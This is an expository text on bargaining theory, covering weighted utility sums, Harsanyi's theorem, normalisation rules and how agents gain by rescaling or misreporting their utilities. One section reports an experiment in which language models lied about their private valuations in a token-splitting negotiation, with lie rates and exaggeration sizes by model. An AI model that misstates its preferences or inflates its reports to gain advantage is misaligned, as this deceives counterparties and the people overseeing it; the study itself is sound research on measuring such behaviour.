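### Why every efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum

When A's scale was halved, the Nash outcome maximised the plain sum of utilities, tied with every other point on the edge from R to Q. On the original scales, it therefore maximises a weighted sum in which A's utility has weight 1 and B's has weight 2. That sum is 14 all along the edge.

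A similar line exists at every efficient point because lotteries make the feasible set convex. This *supporting line* touches the set at that point, and the whole set lies on one side of it. Its slope gives the weights. Conversely, any outcome that maximises a sum with two positive weights is efficient, because a change that helped one agent without hurting the other would raise the sum.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, applies this argument to a machine that two owners build together. The owners' problem then shrinks to choosing a facet of the frontier, which in the cluster means a corner or a straight edge:

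| B's weight, if A's is 1 | Outcomes with the highest sum |
|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | P |
| Exactly 2/3 | P, Q and every mixture of them |
| Between 2/3 and 2 | Q |
| Exactly 2 | Q, R and every mixture of them |
| Above 2 | R |

B's weight of 2 depends on the scale its designer chose for its utilities, so it does not mean that B counts double. If the designer had written 70 for R and 30 for Q, the same edge would have given B a weight of 0.2.

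The table also shows that weights alone do not determine the deal. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains outcomes all lie on the edge from R to Q, so all three maximise the sum with weights 1 and 2. A shared scheduler with those weights could run R every night, leaving A with nothing, and still maximise the sum. Lowering B's weight to 1.99 makes it run Q every night, and raising it to 2.01 makes it run R, so no pair of weights selects only the Nash outcome.

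Critch points out that the weights also don't reflect what each side could get without a deal. Suppose B owned a spare machine worth 4 to it. Equal weights would still select Q, which gives B only 3, and B would refuse. Critch suggests changing the utility functions very slightly so that the frontier is curved and each pair of weights selects a single point. The companies could also write the lottery into the contract, but then the weights would no longer be needed.

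Weights are more useful when the agents have to act separately. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies agents in distant parts of the universe that cannot communicate but might still cooperate because they reason alike. Treutlein proves that when each agent's utility is a sum of contributions from everyone's separate decisions and the frontiers are smooth, the outcome is efficient only if all the agents maximise the same weighted sum.

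Suppose A chooses Monday's schedule and B chooses Tuesday's, and utilities add up over the two nights. If A's weights lead it to choose P and B's lead it to choose R, the total is (10, 7). If they had instead run Q on Monday and, on Tuesday, a lottery giving Q with probability 3/4 and R otherwise, the expected total would have been (14, 7). In the cluster, the agents' weights need not match exactly, since every ratio between 2/3 and 2 selects Q. Treutlein expects a range of weights to select the same point wherever a frontier has corners.

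### Harsanyi's theorem

The supporting line concerns one outcome at a time, but in 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a stronger result about whole rankings. Suppose the shared scheduler has its own preferences over lotteries, which satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Suppose also that it ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever the first is at least as good for both agents, and strictly higher if one of them also strictly prefers it. By Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, the scheduler must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the agents' utilities.

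Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that uses little more than the arithmetic of lotteries. On the cluster, it compares two of them:

- The scheduler tosses a fair coin and runs Q on heads and nothing on tails.
- The scheduler tosses a fair coin to decide which agent gets a chance. On heads, it runs P with probability 0.8. On tails, it runs R with probability 3/7. Otherwise the cluster stays idle.

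A expects 4 from either lottery and B expects 1.5 from either, so both agents are indifferent and the scheduler must be too. Set its utility for the idle cluster at 0, and let p and r be its utilities for P and R. Then half its utility for Q equals half of 0.8p + (3/7)r. Doubling both sides and rearranging gives

scheduler's utility for Q = (p/10) × 8 + (r/7) × 3.

The 8 and the 3 are A's and B's own utilities for Q, so p/10 and r/7 are the weights.

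The theorem does not determine p and r. Whoever sets the weights decides how the scheduler compares A's best night with B's. If the scheduler is indifferent between P and R, the weights are those of the range-normalised sum. With weights of 1 and 2, it is indifferent between running P for certain and running R with probability 5/7.

Critics of the theorem often reject independence for the shared ranking. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that when two people have equal claims to something indivisible, tossing a coin for it is better than handing it to one of them. An expected-utility maximiser can't agree, because it never prefers a lottery to all of its prizes. The Nash product ranks the lottery higher, as Diamond wanted, since it is 0 for P, 0 for R, and 17.5 for a coin toss between them. Ranking all lotteries by the Nash product therefore violates Harsanyi's premises, even though the outcome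 Nash's rule selects always maximises some weighted sum.

Those premises suit a shared machine that has to make many choices consistently. They are less compelling for two agents settling a single deal, because the agents only need to agree on one outcome and don't have to rank the rest.

### Do the weights need a true common scale?

In "Comparing Utilities" (2020), the AI researcher Abram Demski accepts that preferences alone don't determine how many units of B's utility equal one unit of A's, but he argues that people can add utilities anyway. Anyone who wants every improvement that makes nobody worse off, and whose own choices satisfy the expected-utility axioms, already acts as if they had assigned weights to other people's utilities. Someone who refused to make any trade-off could not choose between a charity that saves a few lives in Argentina and one that saves many in Brazil. Demski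 does not claim that any single set of weights is correct, and two altruists could consistently use different ones.

One reply is that choosing the weights requires comparing the agents' utilities again. An improvement that makes neither agent worse off requires no comparison of sizes. But a scheduler that runs Q rather than R takes 4 units from B to give 8 to A, and B's designer can ask why it trades at that rate. The scheduler had to use some rate, but that does not justify its choice of this one.

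Philosophers have had the same argument about Harsanyi's theorem. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, John Broome holds that the theorem assumes comparisons of utility between people, Richard Jeffrey held that it implies them, and Jacob Nebel holds that it does neither. They side with Nebel because the theorem adds the ranker's own utilities, and the weights only connect these to each individual's scale. Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial person must act *as if* comparing utilities, much as a rational gambler acts as if every hypothesis had a probability.

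Bargaining agents can treat the weights as the rate at which they have agreed to trade one agent's utility for the other's, without believing that the weights measure anything. They do have to agree on the weights, and if they want a formula to produce them, they have to accept what the formula treats as equal.

### Equal variance

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue for giving every agent's utility the same variance across the available options. Each agent's normalised utility is

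(utility − mean) / standard deviation,

so its weight is one divided by its standard deviation. They defend this as the method that most plausibly gives everyone "equal say". As Treutlein describes the supporting proof, it assumes a good deal of ignorance about what the others want, and shows that each agent is then equally likely to change which option comes out on top.

The mean and the standard deviation depend on how likely we take each option to be. If the four outcomes in the cluster (nothing, P, Q and R) are equally likely, A's standard deviation is about 4.56 and B's is about 2.87. With A's weight set to 1, B's weight is about 1.59, and Q has the highest weighted sum.

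This dependence on the list of options is a problem because duplicates change the variance, as Armstrong (2018) points out in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. Suppose the software lists four versions each of P and the idle night, differing only in the name of a log file. B's weight rises to about 2.21, and R now has the highest weighted sum. A gets nothing, although no outcome that either agent cares about has changed.

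Irrelevant information has a similar effect. Suppose tonight's choice is equally likely to matter only to A or only to B, and the scheduler will know which before it chooses. Now suppose that in A's case it will also see whether a distant star looks slightly redder or bluer than expected. This adds policies that react to the star, many of which do well for A under one colour and badly under the other. These middling policies halve A's variance and raise A's weight by about 41%. Armstrong considers this a serious problem because nobody could set all the irrelevant facts aside. Scaling each utility by the range between its worst and best values avoids both faults, which surprised Armstrong because he thought it the crudest method.

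Treutlein has a different objection, that variance normalisation can leave an agent worse off than no deal. In his example, two agents get (0, 0) if each acts alone in its own interest. The first could give up 1 unit of utility to provide the second with 3. The second has nothing to offer in return, since its only other action would lower the first agent's utility by 3 and its own by 1. If all four combinations of actions are equally likely, the two utilities have the same variance, so the weights are equal and maximising the sum selects (−1, 3). Every joint plan except (0, 0) makes the first agent worse off than having no deal, so any bargaining rule that respects the disagreement point would leave both agents at (0, 0).

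### Equal worth of control

In *Gains from trade*, Armstrong (2013) wants the weights to reflect power. He imagines a galactic republic meeting a slug that may own one leaf. If the two counted equally on some abstract scale, much of the galaxy's industry would end up growing leaves for the slug, which the republic would never accept.

His *mutual worth* solution asks how much each agent would gain by controlling the other's decisions as well as its own. The agent's utility is 0 at the disagreement point (his "default") and 1 at the outcome it would then bring about (its "utopia"):

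weight = 1 / (utility at utopia − utility at default).

The agents maximise the sum of these normalised utilities. The republic's utility gets a very large weight because the republic would gain at most a leaf from controlling the slug. The slug would gain a galaxy from controlling the republic, so its utility gets a weight near zero. In the cluster, an agent that controlled both signatures would run its own favourite schedule, so the weights are 1/10 and 1/7. The resulting sum matches the range-normalised sum and selects Q.

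The two rules can give different outcomes when an agreement can be worse than disagreement for one side. One agent's utopia may leave the other below its default, and so may the outcome. Armstrong's example is a deal worth (1/2, −1/4) on the normalised scales. If no other deal has a higher sum, the agents adopt it and the second agent ends up below its default. They would do so even if a deal worth (0.1, 0.1) were available.

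He accepts this because an agent that doesn't know whom it will meet can expect to gain as often as it loses. Over two mirror-image encounters, it gains 1/2 in one and loses 1/4 in the other, an average gain of 1/8. Banning deals in which either agent loses would rule out both. By the same reasoning, which resembles Pivato's case for the range-normalised sum, his rule does better on average than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

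Readers of the post objected to the assumption of symmetry, because most agents have some idea of how they compare with the partners they are likely to meet. They also found cases where the rule gives strange results. In Wei Dai's example, two agents each have utility equal to the resources they hold. Alice has 51 machine-hours and Carol has 49. Control over Carol is worth 49 to Alice, and control over Alice is worth 51 to Carol, so their weights are 1/49 and 1/51. Alice's hours count for slightly more, so maximising the sum gives her all 100. If the starting amounts were swapped, Carol would get everything. Another reader noted that Alice should therefore refuse an offer, made before they bargain, of 1 extra hour for herself and 5 for Carol, because it would put Carol ahead.

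Armstrong agreed and replied that any rule that maximises a sum nearly always picks an endpoint of a straight frontier. He also offered a version restricted to deals that leave no agent worse off than the default, but expected it to do worse on average when agents know nothing about their future partners.

In a discussion of Armstrong's later post, a reader proposed a more familiar scale, on which one dollar is worth the same to every party. This works badly when an agent hardly cares about money, because scaling up the value it places on a dollar also magnifies everything else it wants. Reductions in an agent's weight can also be self-reinforcing. If an agent values each extra dollar less the more it has, spending less on it makes a dollar worth more to it, which lowers its weight and reduces the spending again, until it gets nothing.

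Each of these methods can also reward an agent for lying about its preferences, a problem that later sections take up.

### Signing before or after a coin toss

Weighted sums have one advantage over Nash's solution. Suppose a fair coin toss will decide whether the cluster runs at full or reduced capacity. At full capacity, the agents face the usual choice between P, Q and R. At reduced capacity, the cluster can run only A's jobs, worth (2, 0), or only B's, worth (0, 7). The agents could bargain after the toss or sign a contract beforehand that covers both cases.

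If they wait until after the first toss and then use Nash's rule, they get (7, 3.5) at full capacity and (1, 3.5) at reduced capacity, where they toss another coin for the machines. The average is (4, 3.5). If they sign a contract before the first toss, they can agree to run Q at full capacity and B's jobs at reduced capacity, for an average of (4, 5). This has the largest product of expected gains, 20, so Nash's rule selects it before the toss. A expects 4 either way, but B expects 1.5 less if they wait.

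| Rule | Bargaining after the toss | Bargaining before the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (4, 3.5) | (4, 5) |
| Equal gains | (3.11, 3.11) | (4.4, 4.4) |
| Sum with equal weights | (4, 5) | (4, 5) |

Applying Nash's rule after the toss loses utility because the rule in effect weights the agents' utilities differently in each case. Its outcome at full capacity corresponds to a weight of 2 on B's utility for each 1 on A's, and its outcome at reduced capacity to a weight of 2/7. The schedulers that used different weights on Monday and Tuesday wasted utility for the same reason. A sum with fixed weights avoids this because the plan with the highest expected total is the one that has the highest total in each case.

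Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that any efficient and linear rule must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum of utilities with fixed weights. A rule is linear if applying it to a lottery over problems gives the same result as applying it to each problem and averaging. Myerson also proved a theorem that replaces linearity with concavity, a weaker condition under which no agent expects to lose by settling early. Any rule that satisfies concavity, efficiency and independence of irrelevant alternatives must be either utilitarian or egalitarian, as the equal-gains rule is.

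Nash's rule satisfies efficiency and independence but belongs to neither family, so in some problems it must make an agent want to wait. This happens in the example if A's jobs at reduced capacity are worth 4 instead of 2. Bargaining after the toss then gives A an average of 4.5, while the contract signed beforehand still gives it 4. B gets 3.5 if they wait and 5 if they don't, so A wants to wait and B wants to bargain before the toss.

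The fixed-weight and equal-gains rules remove that dispute only because they use the same exchange rate between the two agents' utilities in every problem. The range-normalised sum doesn't remove it, because it recalculates the weights for each problem. Two agents without a common scale must therefore either use a rule whose outcome doesn't depend on the arbitrary units of utility and accept that timing matters, or fix an exchange rate in advance and justify it.

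An early contract also needs stronger commitment, because one agent will want to reopen it whichever way the coin lands. If the cluster runs at reduced capacity, A gets nothing under the contract but would get an expected utility of 1 from new talks. If it runs at full capacity, B gets 3 but would get 3.5 from new talks.

### Agents with different forecasts

So far both agents have assigned the same probabilities to every chance event. If their probabilities differ, maximising a sum with fixed weights can be inefficient when each agent judges the result by its own probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) write that Harsanyi's theorems do not extend well to the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which each person's choices reveal their own probabilities as well as their utilities. Economists treat that framework as standard, so the difficulty affects any use of the theorems.

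Critch worked out what replaces the fixed sum. A machine acts for two players who have different beliefs, and it makes observations before it chooses. Its plan is efficient, judged by each player's own expectations, exactly when there are starting weights such that after every observation it maximises

The weighted sum is (A's weight × A's probability for the observation × A's expected utility) + (B's weight × B's probability for the observation × B's expected utility).

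Each expected utility here uses that player's own beliefs, given the observation. The proof first uses the supporting line to show that an efficient plan maximises a weighted sum of the two players' overall expected utilities. Each player's overall expected utility is an average over the possible observations, weighted by that player's probabilities for them. The sum therefore splits into one term for each observation, and the machine can maximise each term separately.

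Suppose that a sensor in the cluster room will read either high or low before tonight's run. The reading has no effect on the jobs. A gives "high" a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.1. With starting weights of 1 and 2, the shared scheduler compares the schedules like this:

| Reading | A's weight | B's weight | Score of P | Score of Q | Score of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 9 | 7.8 | 1.4 |
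| Low | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 1 | 6.2 | 12.6 |

The plan is to run P if the reading is high and R if it is low. By their own forecasts, A expects 0.9 × 10 = 9 and B expects 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. Both prefer this to the 7 and 3.5 they would get from the Nash outcome without the sensor. No scheduler with fixed weights can follow the plan, because it would choose P only if B's weight were at most 2/3 of A's, and R only if B's weight were at least twice A's.

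Critch's own example uses the same forecasts. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake, and each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. The robot's camera will show the cake as either red or green, and each owner is 90% sure of a different colour. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour, each expects a utility of 27, compared with 20 from an even split. Critch describes such a machine as settling bets between its owners. If the owners have the same beliefs, they assign equal probabilities to any observation, so the probabilities cancel out and leave Harsanyi's fixed weights.

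One can doubt that these deals are improvements, because the two agents cannot both be right about the sensor. If the probability of "high" is actually one half, the plan amounts to the inefficient coin flip between P and R. The agents agree on the plan only because they disagree about the facts, which economists call "spurious unanimity".

Critch's theorem assumes that each player knows the other's beliefs and has already taken them into account. That is a demanding assumption for two programs whose forecasts are as far apart as 0.9 and 0.1. If B's forecast came from a maintenance log that A had not seen, A would do better to ask for the log, and might offer B some of its own weight in exchange. Critch lists this trade in information among the problems his theorem leaves open.

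The shift in weights also accumulates, because each new observation multiplies them again, as Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses. Suppose A gives each of ten sensor readings a probability of 0.6, and B gives each 0.4. Each reading multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by 1.5, so all ten multiply it by about 58. If the weights started at 1 for A and 2 for B, A's utility now counts about 29 times as much as B's, and the scheduler runs P every night. B accepted these terms because it expected to be the better forecaster. By the tenth reading, it would rather go back to an idle cluster and a new negotiation, so the agreement lasts only if B cannot switch the scheduler off.

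## Can an agent gain by rescaling its utility function?

Suppose the cluster's operator asks each company to submit its agent's utility function as a file, and a program then applies a fixed bargaining rule to the two files. A's designer could submit 20 for P and 16 for Q instead of 10 and 8. The new file is as accurate as the old one, because it describes the same preferences over lotteries. Whether the change helps A depends on the rule. The table gives the agents' utilities (A, B) on the original scales:

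| Rule | Original files | A doubles its numbers | A halves its numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (8, 3) | (10, 0) | Tie between Q, R and their mixtures |
| Equal gains | (4.67, 4.67) | (2.8, 5.6) | (7, 3.5) |
| Nash | (7, 3.5) | (7, 3.5) | (7, 3.5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (5.83, 4.08) | (5.83, 4.08) | (5.83, 4.08) |
| Range-normalised sum | (8, 3) | (8, 3) | (8, 3) |

Under the plain sum, an agent can gain by inflating its utility numbers. The original totals are 10 for P, 11 for Q and 7 for R, so the program runs Q. If A doubles its numbers, P scores 20 and Q scores 19, so A gets the whole cluster. If B triples its numbers and A doesn't change its own, R scores 21 against 17 for Q, and B's utility rises from 3 to 7. Pivato notes that players can easily manipulate the plain sum in this way.

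Under equal gains, an agent benefits from scaling its utilities down. When A halves its numbers, the rule has to give A more before the two reported gains are equal, and A's true utility rises from 14/3 to 7. If A multiplies its numbers by 3/8, it gets Q, and if it divides them by ten, it gets about 9.4 of its possible 10. Aziz (2019) notes in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* that maximising the sum favours the agents with the most magnified utilities, while an egalitarian rule follows the concerns of the agent with the most scaled-down ones.

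Rescaling also includes adding a constant, but this doesn't affect either rule. The constant changes the sum by the same amount for every outcome, and it cancels out of any gain over disagreement. But if equal gains were carelessly defined to equalise the utility numbers themselves, an agent could exploit it by adding a constant. For example, A could subtract 5 from all its numbers, including the one for the idle cluster. Q would then have a utility of 3 for each agent, and the rule would select it.

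The other three rules also measure gains from the disagreement point, so constants cancel there too. Multiplying A's numbers by a positive factor has no effect, for these reasons:

- Nash: the factor multiplies every product alike.
- Kalai-Smorodinsky: the factor multiplies both A's gain and A's largest possible gain, so the fraction stays the same.
- Range-normalised sum: the rule divides A's gains by the largest of them, which cancels the factor.

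Ignoring the scale would be a mistake if the scale carried information. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) gives the example of utilities that represent how much each agent would pay for an outcome. The plain sum is then a natural choice because it equals the economic surplus, and an agent that doubled its numbers would be misstating what it would pay. The two schedulers' numbers, however, come only from choices between lotteries, so even an auditor who read all of A's source code would find nothing that made 10 a more correct number for P than 20.

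### What happens when both agents rescale?

B's designer can also edit a file to rescale B's utilities. Under the plain sum, the two agents' multipliers act as weights, so the program runs R if B's multiplier is more than twice A's, P if A's is more than 1.5 times B's, and Q in between.

Without a limit on the numbers, this contest has no stable outcome. Whichever joint plan the program runs, at least one agent gets less than its best and could have done better by writing larger numbers. If the companies submit their files one after the other, the second one wins. Choosing multipliers at random doesn't help either. Whatever distribution B draws from, A can pick a multiplier so large that it almost certainly exceeds 1.5 times B's, which brings A's expected utility as close to 10 as it likes. B can get as close to 7 in the same way. A stable outcome would therefore have to give A an expected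 utility of 10 and B an expected utility of 7, which no joint plan does. The equal-gains rule leads to the same kind of race, but with multipliers shrinking towards zero.

A common cap stops the race. Suppose the operator requires every file to give the idle cluster 0 and no outcome more than 100. Larger numbers never hurt an agent under the plain sum, so both agents use the whole range:

| Schedule | A's file | B's file | Total |
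|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Q | 80 | 42.9 | 122.9 |
| R | 0 | 100 | 100 |

These totals are the scores of the range-normalised sum, apart from a factor of 100, and the program runs Q. The result is stable if the agents can only rescale. By using its whole range, A guarantees itself at least 8 whatever multiplier B chooses, and B can likewise guarantee itself at least 3. Q is the only feasible outcome that gives each agent at least its guaranteed amount.

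For the equal-gains rule, the operator would need a floor instead, such as requiring each agent's best outcome to score at least 1. Both agents would scale their utilities down to the floor, and the rule would then give each agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain. This is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which Pivato calls "relative egalitarian". So with a suitable limit, self-interested rescaling turns each of the two vulnerable rules into one that rescaling can't affect.

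The cap has to be the same for both agents. If B's cap is more than 1.4 times A's, the program runs R. Software always has some cap, since a number format can only hold numbers up to a certain size, but the caps may differ. A common 32-bit format stops at about 3 × 10³⁸ and the 64-bit version at about 10³⁰⁸. If A's company used the first and B's the second, B would get the cluster every night.

Aziz lists preventing such contests among the reasons computer scientists normalise utilities. Without normalisation, an agent that reports the highest value for every item gets every item. He also mentions fairness, since giving every voter the same total to spread over the options resembles giving everyone one vote. But he claims only that normalisation blocks "certain trivial manipulation actions", and other manipulations remain possible.

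### Can an agent gain by changing its claimed best outcome?

Under a normalised rule, an agent can still try to move one of the points that fix its scale, such as its best outcome. This changes the ratios between utility differences, so it misreports the agent's preferences instead of only rescaling its utility function.

Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, A can gain by reporting a utility of 13 for P instead of 10, while leaving Q at 8. This report implies that A is indifferent between Q and a lottery that yields P with probability 8/13, about 62%, when the true probability is 80%. The rule then selects the point where A gets the same fraction, t, of 13 as B gets of 7. Between R and Q, 7t = 7 − 6.5t, so t = 14/27. A's utility rises from 5.83 to 6.74, and B's falls from 4.08 to 3.63. The agreement is a lottery over Q and R, so the program never runs P, the schedule whose utility A misreported.

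A can do worse than by telling the truth if it exaggerates too much. If it claims 15 for P, mixtures of P and R appear better than Q for both agents. The rule then selects a fair coin toss between P and R, which is worth only 5 to A. The limit is 14, and A needs to know B's utilities to work it out.

A could also tell the truth about P, Q and R and lie about another outcome. Suppose the cluster can run a benchmark test that is useless to both companies. If A claims to value the test at 13, its claimed best outcome is again worth 13, and it again gets 6.74. Exaggerating too much would be even worse for A here, because the coin toss would be between R and the test, which are both worth nothing to A.

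Under the mutual worth rule, an agent can gain by claiming to want less. In the example where Alice has 51 machine-hours and Carol has 49, the rule gives Alice all 100. Suppose Carol claims that she has no use for more than 90 hours. Control over Alice then appears to be worth only 41 hours to Carol, so Carol's weight rises from 1/51 to 1/41, above Alice's 1/49. The rule now gives Carol 90 hours and Alice 10.

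Alice can respond by claiming that 80 hours are enough for her. Her weight becomes 1/29, and she gets 80 hours. If they keep undercutting each other, they eventually claim to want barely more than they already have, and the rule gives them close to their original 51 and 49. Nothing is lost in this example, because the rule only moves hours from one agent to the other.

These two incentives match the ones in the rescaling contest. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution equalises the agents' gains as fractions of their best possible gains, so an agent wants to claim a higher best outcome to make its own fraction look smaller. Because the mutual worth rule maximises a sum of gains, an agent wants its gains to look large under that rule.

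### What if the best outcome is out of reach?

Suppose A also has a very strong preference for the Milky Way to contain an odd number of stars. Both agents know that the number is even and that no schedule can change it. A's utility is its usual 0 to 10, plus 90 if the number is odd, so its best conceivable outcome is worth 100.

If a rule normalises over all conceivable outcomes, this wish changes who gets the cluster. Under a range-normalised sum, it cuts A's weight from 1/10 to 1/100. P then scores 0.10, Q scores 0.51 and R scores 1, so the rule picks R and A gets nothing. But under a Kalai-Smorodinsky rule with the same range, A benefits. Even the whole cluster would satisfy only a tenth of A's wishes. To satisfy the same fraction of each agent's wishes, the rule therefore gives A 9.55 and B only 0.67.

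Neither result is reasonable, because A would make the same choices between schedules without the wish. Both rules avoid the problem if they count only feasible outcomes, as their standard definitions do. The stars then add the same amount to A's utility for every schedule and for the idle cluster, so the agreements are again Q and (5.83, 4.08).

Counting unreachable outcomes would also reward lies that are hard to detect. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky version, B's designer would benefit from inventing an astronomical wish of its own, and no choice between schedules could show that the wish was false. Under the sum, an agent that really had such a wish would hide it. Restricting the rule to feasible outcomes prevents this only if the agents agree on which outcomes are feasible. A's designer might argue that outcomes using the larger cluster planned for next year should count.

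Some systems fix the total of an agent's numbers instead of the maximum. Suppose each scheduler has 100 points to spread over three machines, and each machine goes to whichever agent gave it more points:

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | True value to A of what it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's points | 35 | 45 | 20 | |
| A's points, if truthful | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| A's points, if it misreports | 40 | 50 | 10 | 90 |

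A moves points from a machine it would win anyway to one it would otherwise lose. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) finds the same pattern under an egalitarian rule for dividing goods, where an agent gains from a small misreport that raises its losing bids and lowers its winning ones.

The trick requires some knowledge of the other agent. If B had given the first machine 50 points, A would have lost it. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) studies agents that lie only when the lie can't leave them worse off than telling the truth. With three or more goods, such an agent can find a safe lie if it knows one other agent's report, but not if it knows none. When there are only two agents, knowing one other report means knowing all of them.

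### Do language models inflate their numbers?

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran a contest of this kind with language models. Two copies of the same model had to split 100 tokens. Each had a private "true valuation", a number between 1 and 100. They talked for three rounds, then each committed to a stated valuation. If they stated s and s′, the first received 100 × s/(s + s′) tokens.

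This rule is as sensitive to scale as the plain sum. If two agents value the tokens at 1 and 80 and state this truthfully, the first gets about 1 token. If it states 80 instead, it gets 50, and if it states 8,000, it gets 99. Stating a larger number always brings an agent more tokens, so without a penalty each agent does best to state the largest number allowed. The software set this limit at 10¹². If both agents stated that number, each would get 50 tokens whatever its true valuation.

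The researchers varied three things:

- The instructions ranged from a demand for honesty to explicit permission to misrepresent. In between were a prompt about reaching agreement, no extra instruction, and a prompt about maximising one's own payoff.
- The expected audit penalty for a misstatement was 0, 80 or 250 units of utility. They chose 80 so that lying would break even for the most unequal pairs of valuations, and 250 so that it would never pay.
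- The larger valuation in a pair was at most 3 times the smaller, about 10 times, or roughly 50 to 100 times.

With six models and 20 runs per combination, this came to 5,400 runs. The researchers counted a stated valuation as a lie if it exceeded the true one by more than 10%.

The penalty had the largest effect, with an average slope of 0.250 across the models, compared with 0.112 for the instructions and 0.034 for the gap between the valuations. At a penalty of 250, five of the six models almost stopped lying, but the lie rate of Llama 3.3 70B barely changed. Llama was the only model that did not reason before answering, and it had the lowest overall lie rate, at 9.5%. Zaman and colleagues suggest that it was failing to weigh the costs and benefits of lying rather than being more honest.

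The models also differed in how much they exaggerated when they lied:

| Model | Share of lies that overstated by more than 200 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1% |

Llama and Claude typically lied by small margins, such as stating 11 for a true 10. The other four often stated numbers orders of magnitude too large, and some statements reached the 10¹² limit when the instructions permitted misrepresentation. (It is uncertain which versions of two models took part, because the paper's list of software identifiers gives GPT-5 for "GPT-5.5" and DeepSeek V3.2 for "DeepSeek V4 Pro".)

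In one published conversation, two copies of Claude had valuations of 1 and 80 and faced no penalty. The second remarked that "proportional inflation just cancels out", and both came to favour an even split. The first proposed that both state 1, and later that both state 10, but the second refused each time because the number was not its true valuation. In the end both stated 80, which was scored as a lie by the first agent only. The first kept to the agreement, although it was not binding and the agent could have taken 99 tokens by stating 8,000.

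The experiment reproduces the incentive to rescale, but it measures willingness to lie. If an agent's utility is its valuation times its tokens, and there is no penalty, then agents with valuations of 1 and 80 have the same preferences, because both choose whichever lottery has the higher expected number of tokens. Stating 80 instead of 1 is then a pure rescaling. But the prompt told each model its true valuation, so a model that cared about honesty had a reason not to overstate it. A's designer has no such reason when choosing between 10 and 20 for P. The experiment may therefore understate how readily the same models would rescale a utility function.

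It also does not show what happens when a heavy exaggerator meets a modest one, because each model played only against itself. Under the formula, an agent that stated 10,000 against an opponent's 11 would get 99.9 of the 100 tokens.

The audit could deter lying because each agent had a true valuation to compare with its statement. An audit could also catch A claiming 13 for P while leaving Q at 8, if the auditor could observe how A chooses between Q and gambles on P. It could not catch A doubling all its numbers, so only the bargaining rule or a common limit on the numbers can protect against that.

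## Can an agent gain by misreporting what it prefers?

Rescaling the utilities in A's file doesn't change the result of Nash's rule, but the result does depend on the ratios between A's utility differences, which A's designer can falsify. In each of the reports below, A assigns 0 to the idle cluster and 10 to P, and B reports truthfully.

| A's claim for Q | A's claim for R | Lottery that Nash's rule selects | True utilities (A, B) |
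|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (true) | 0 (true) | Q 7/8, R 1/8 | (7, 3.5) |
| 8 | −8/3 or lower | Q for certain | (8, 3) |
| 0 | −14 | P 1/2, Q 1/2 | (9, 1.5) |
| −40 | −110 | P 9/10, Q 1/10 | (9.8, 0.3) |
| 0 | 0 | P 1/2, R 1/2 | (5, 3.5) |

Under the honest agreement, R has a probability of 1/8. Suppose A claims that R would leave it worse off than an idle cluster by some amount r. Starting from Q, shifting a small probability q to R raises B's gain of 3 by 4q and lowers A's apparent gain of 8 by (8 + r)q. The product of the gains rises only if 4/3 exceeds (8 + r)/8, so r must be below 8/3. If r is 8/3 or more, the agreement excludes R.

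If A also claims that Q is worth nothing to it, P seems to be the only schedule that benefits A. In a lottery that selects P with probability p and Q otherwise, the apparent gains are 10p and 3(1 − p), and their product is largest at p = 1/2. A's true utility is then 9, because it actually likes Q. The settlement looks balanced because each agent seems to get half of its largest possible gain, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule selects the same lottery.

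The last lie in the table fails for the same reason that claiming too high a value for P failed under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. It makes mixtures of P and R look better than Q, and A ends up with 5.

### Why every efficient and symmetric rule rewards some lie

In 2011, Stuart Armstrong gave a picture proof that the problem isn't specific to these two rules. He adds in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong 2013) that the proof still works if the disagreement point isn't taken from the agents' reports.

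The proof uses two bargaining problems, each with five options. A lie by B in the first problem and a lie by A in the second produce exactly the same reports:

| Option | True utilities, first problem | Reports in both problems | True utilities, second problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0.95, 0.95) | (0.95, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) |
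| 5 | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) |

Suppose some efficient and symmetric rule never rewards a lie. When both agents report honestly in the first problem, the rule selects option 2, the only efficient outcome with equal utilities, and B gets 0.95. Now suppose B claims option 2 is worth only 0.4 to it. According to the reports, the efficient outcomes are the lotteries over options 1 and 2 and those over options 2 and 3. Any lottery over options 1 and 2 that gives option 1 some probability is truly worth more than 0.95 to B, so to avoid rewarding the lie, the rule must select option 2 or a lottery over options 2 and 3.

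In the second problem, the rule selects option 5 when both agents report honestly, and A gets 0.55. If A inflates its utilities for options 2 and 4, the reports become identical to those that B's lie produced, so the rule must again select option 2 or a lottery over options 2 and 3. A's true utilities for those options are 0.6 and 1, so A gets at least 0.6. A therefore gains by lying, which contradicts the assumption.

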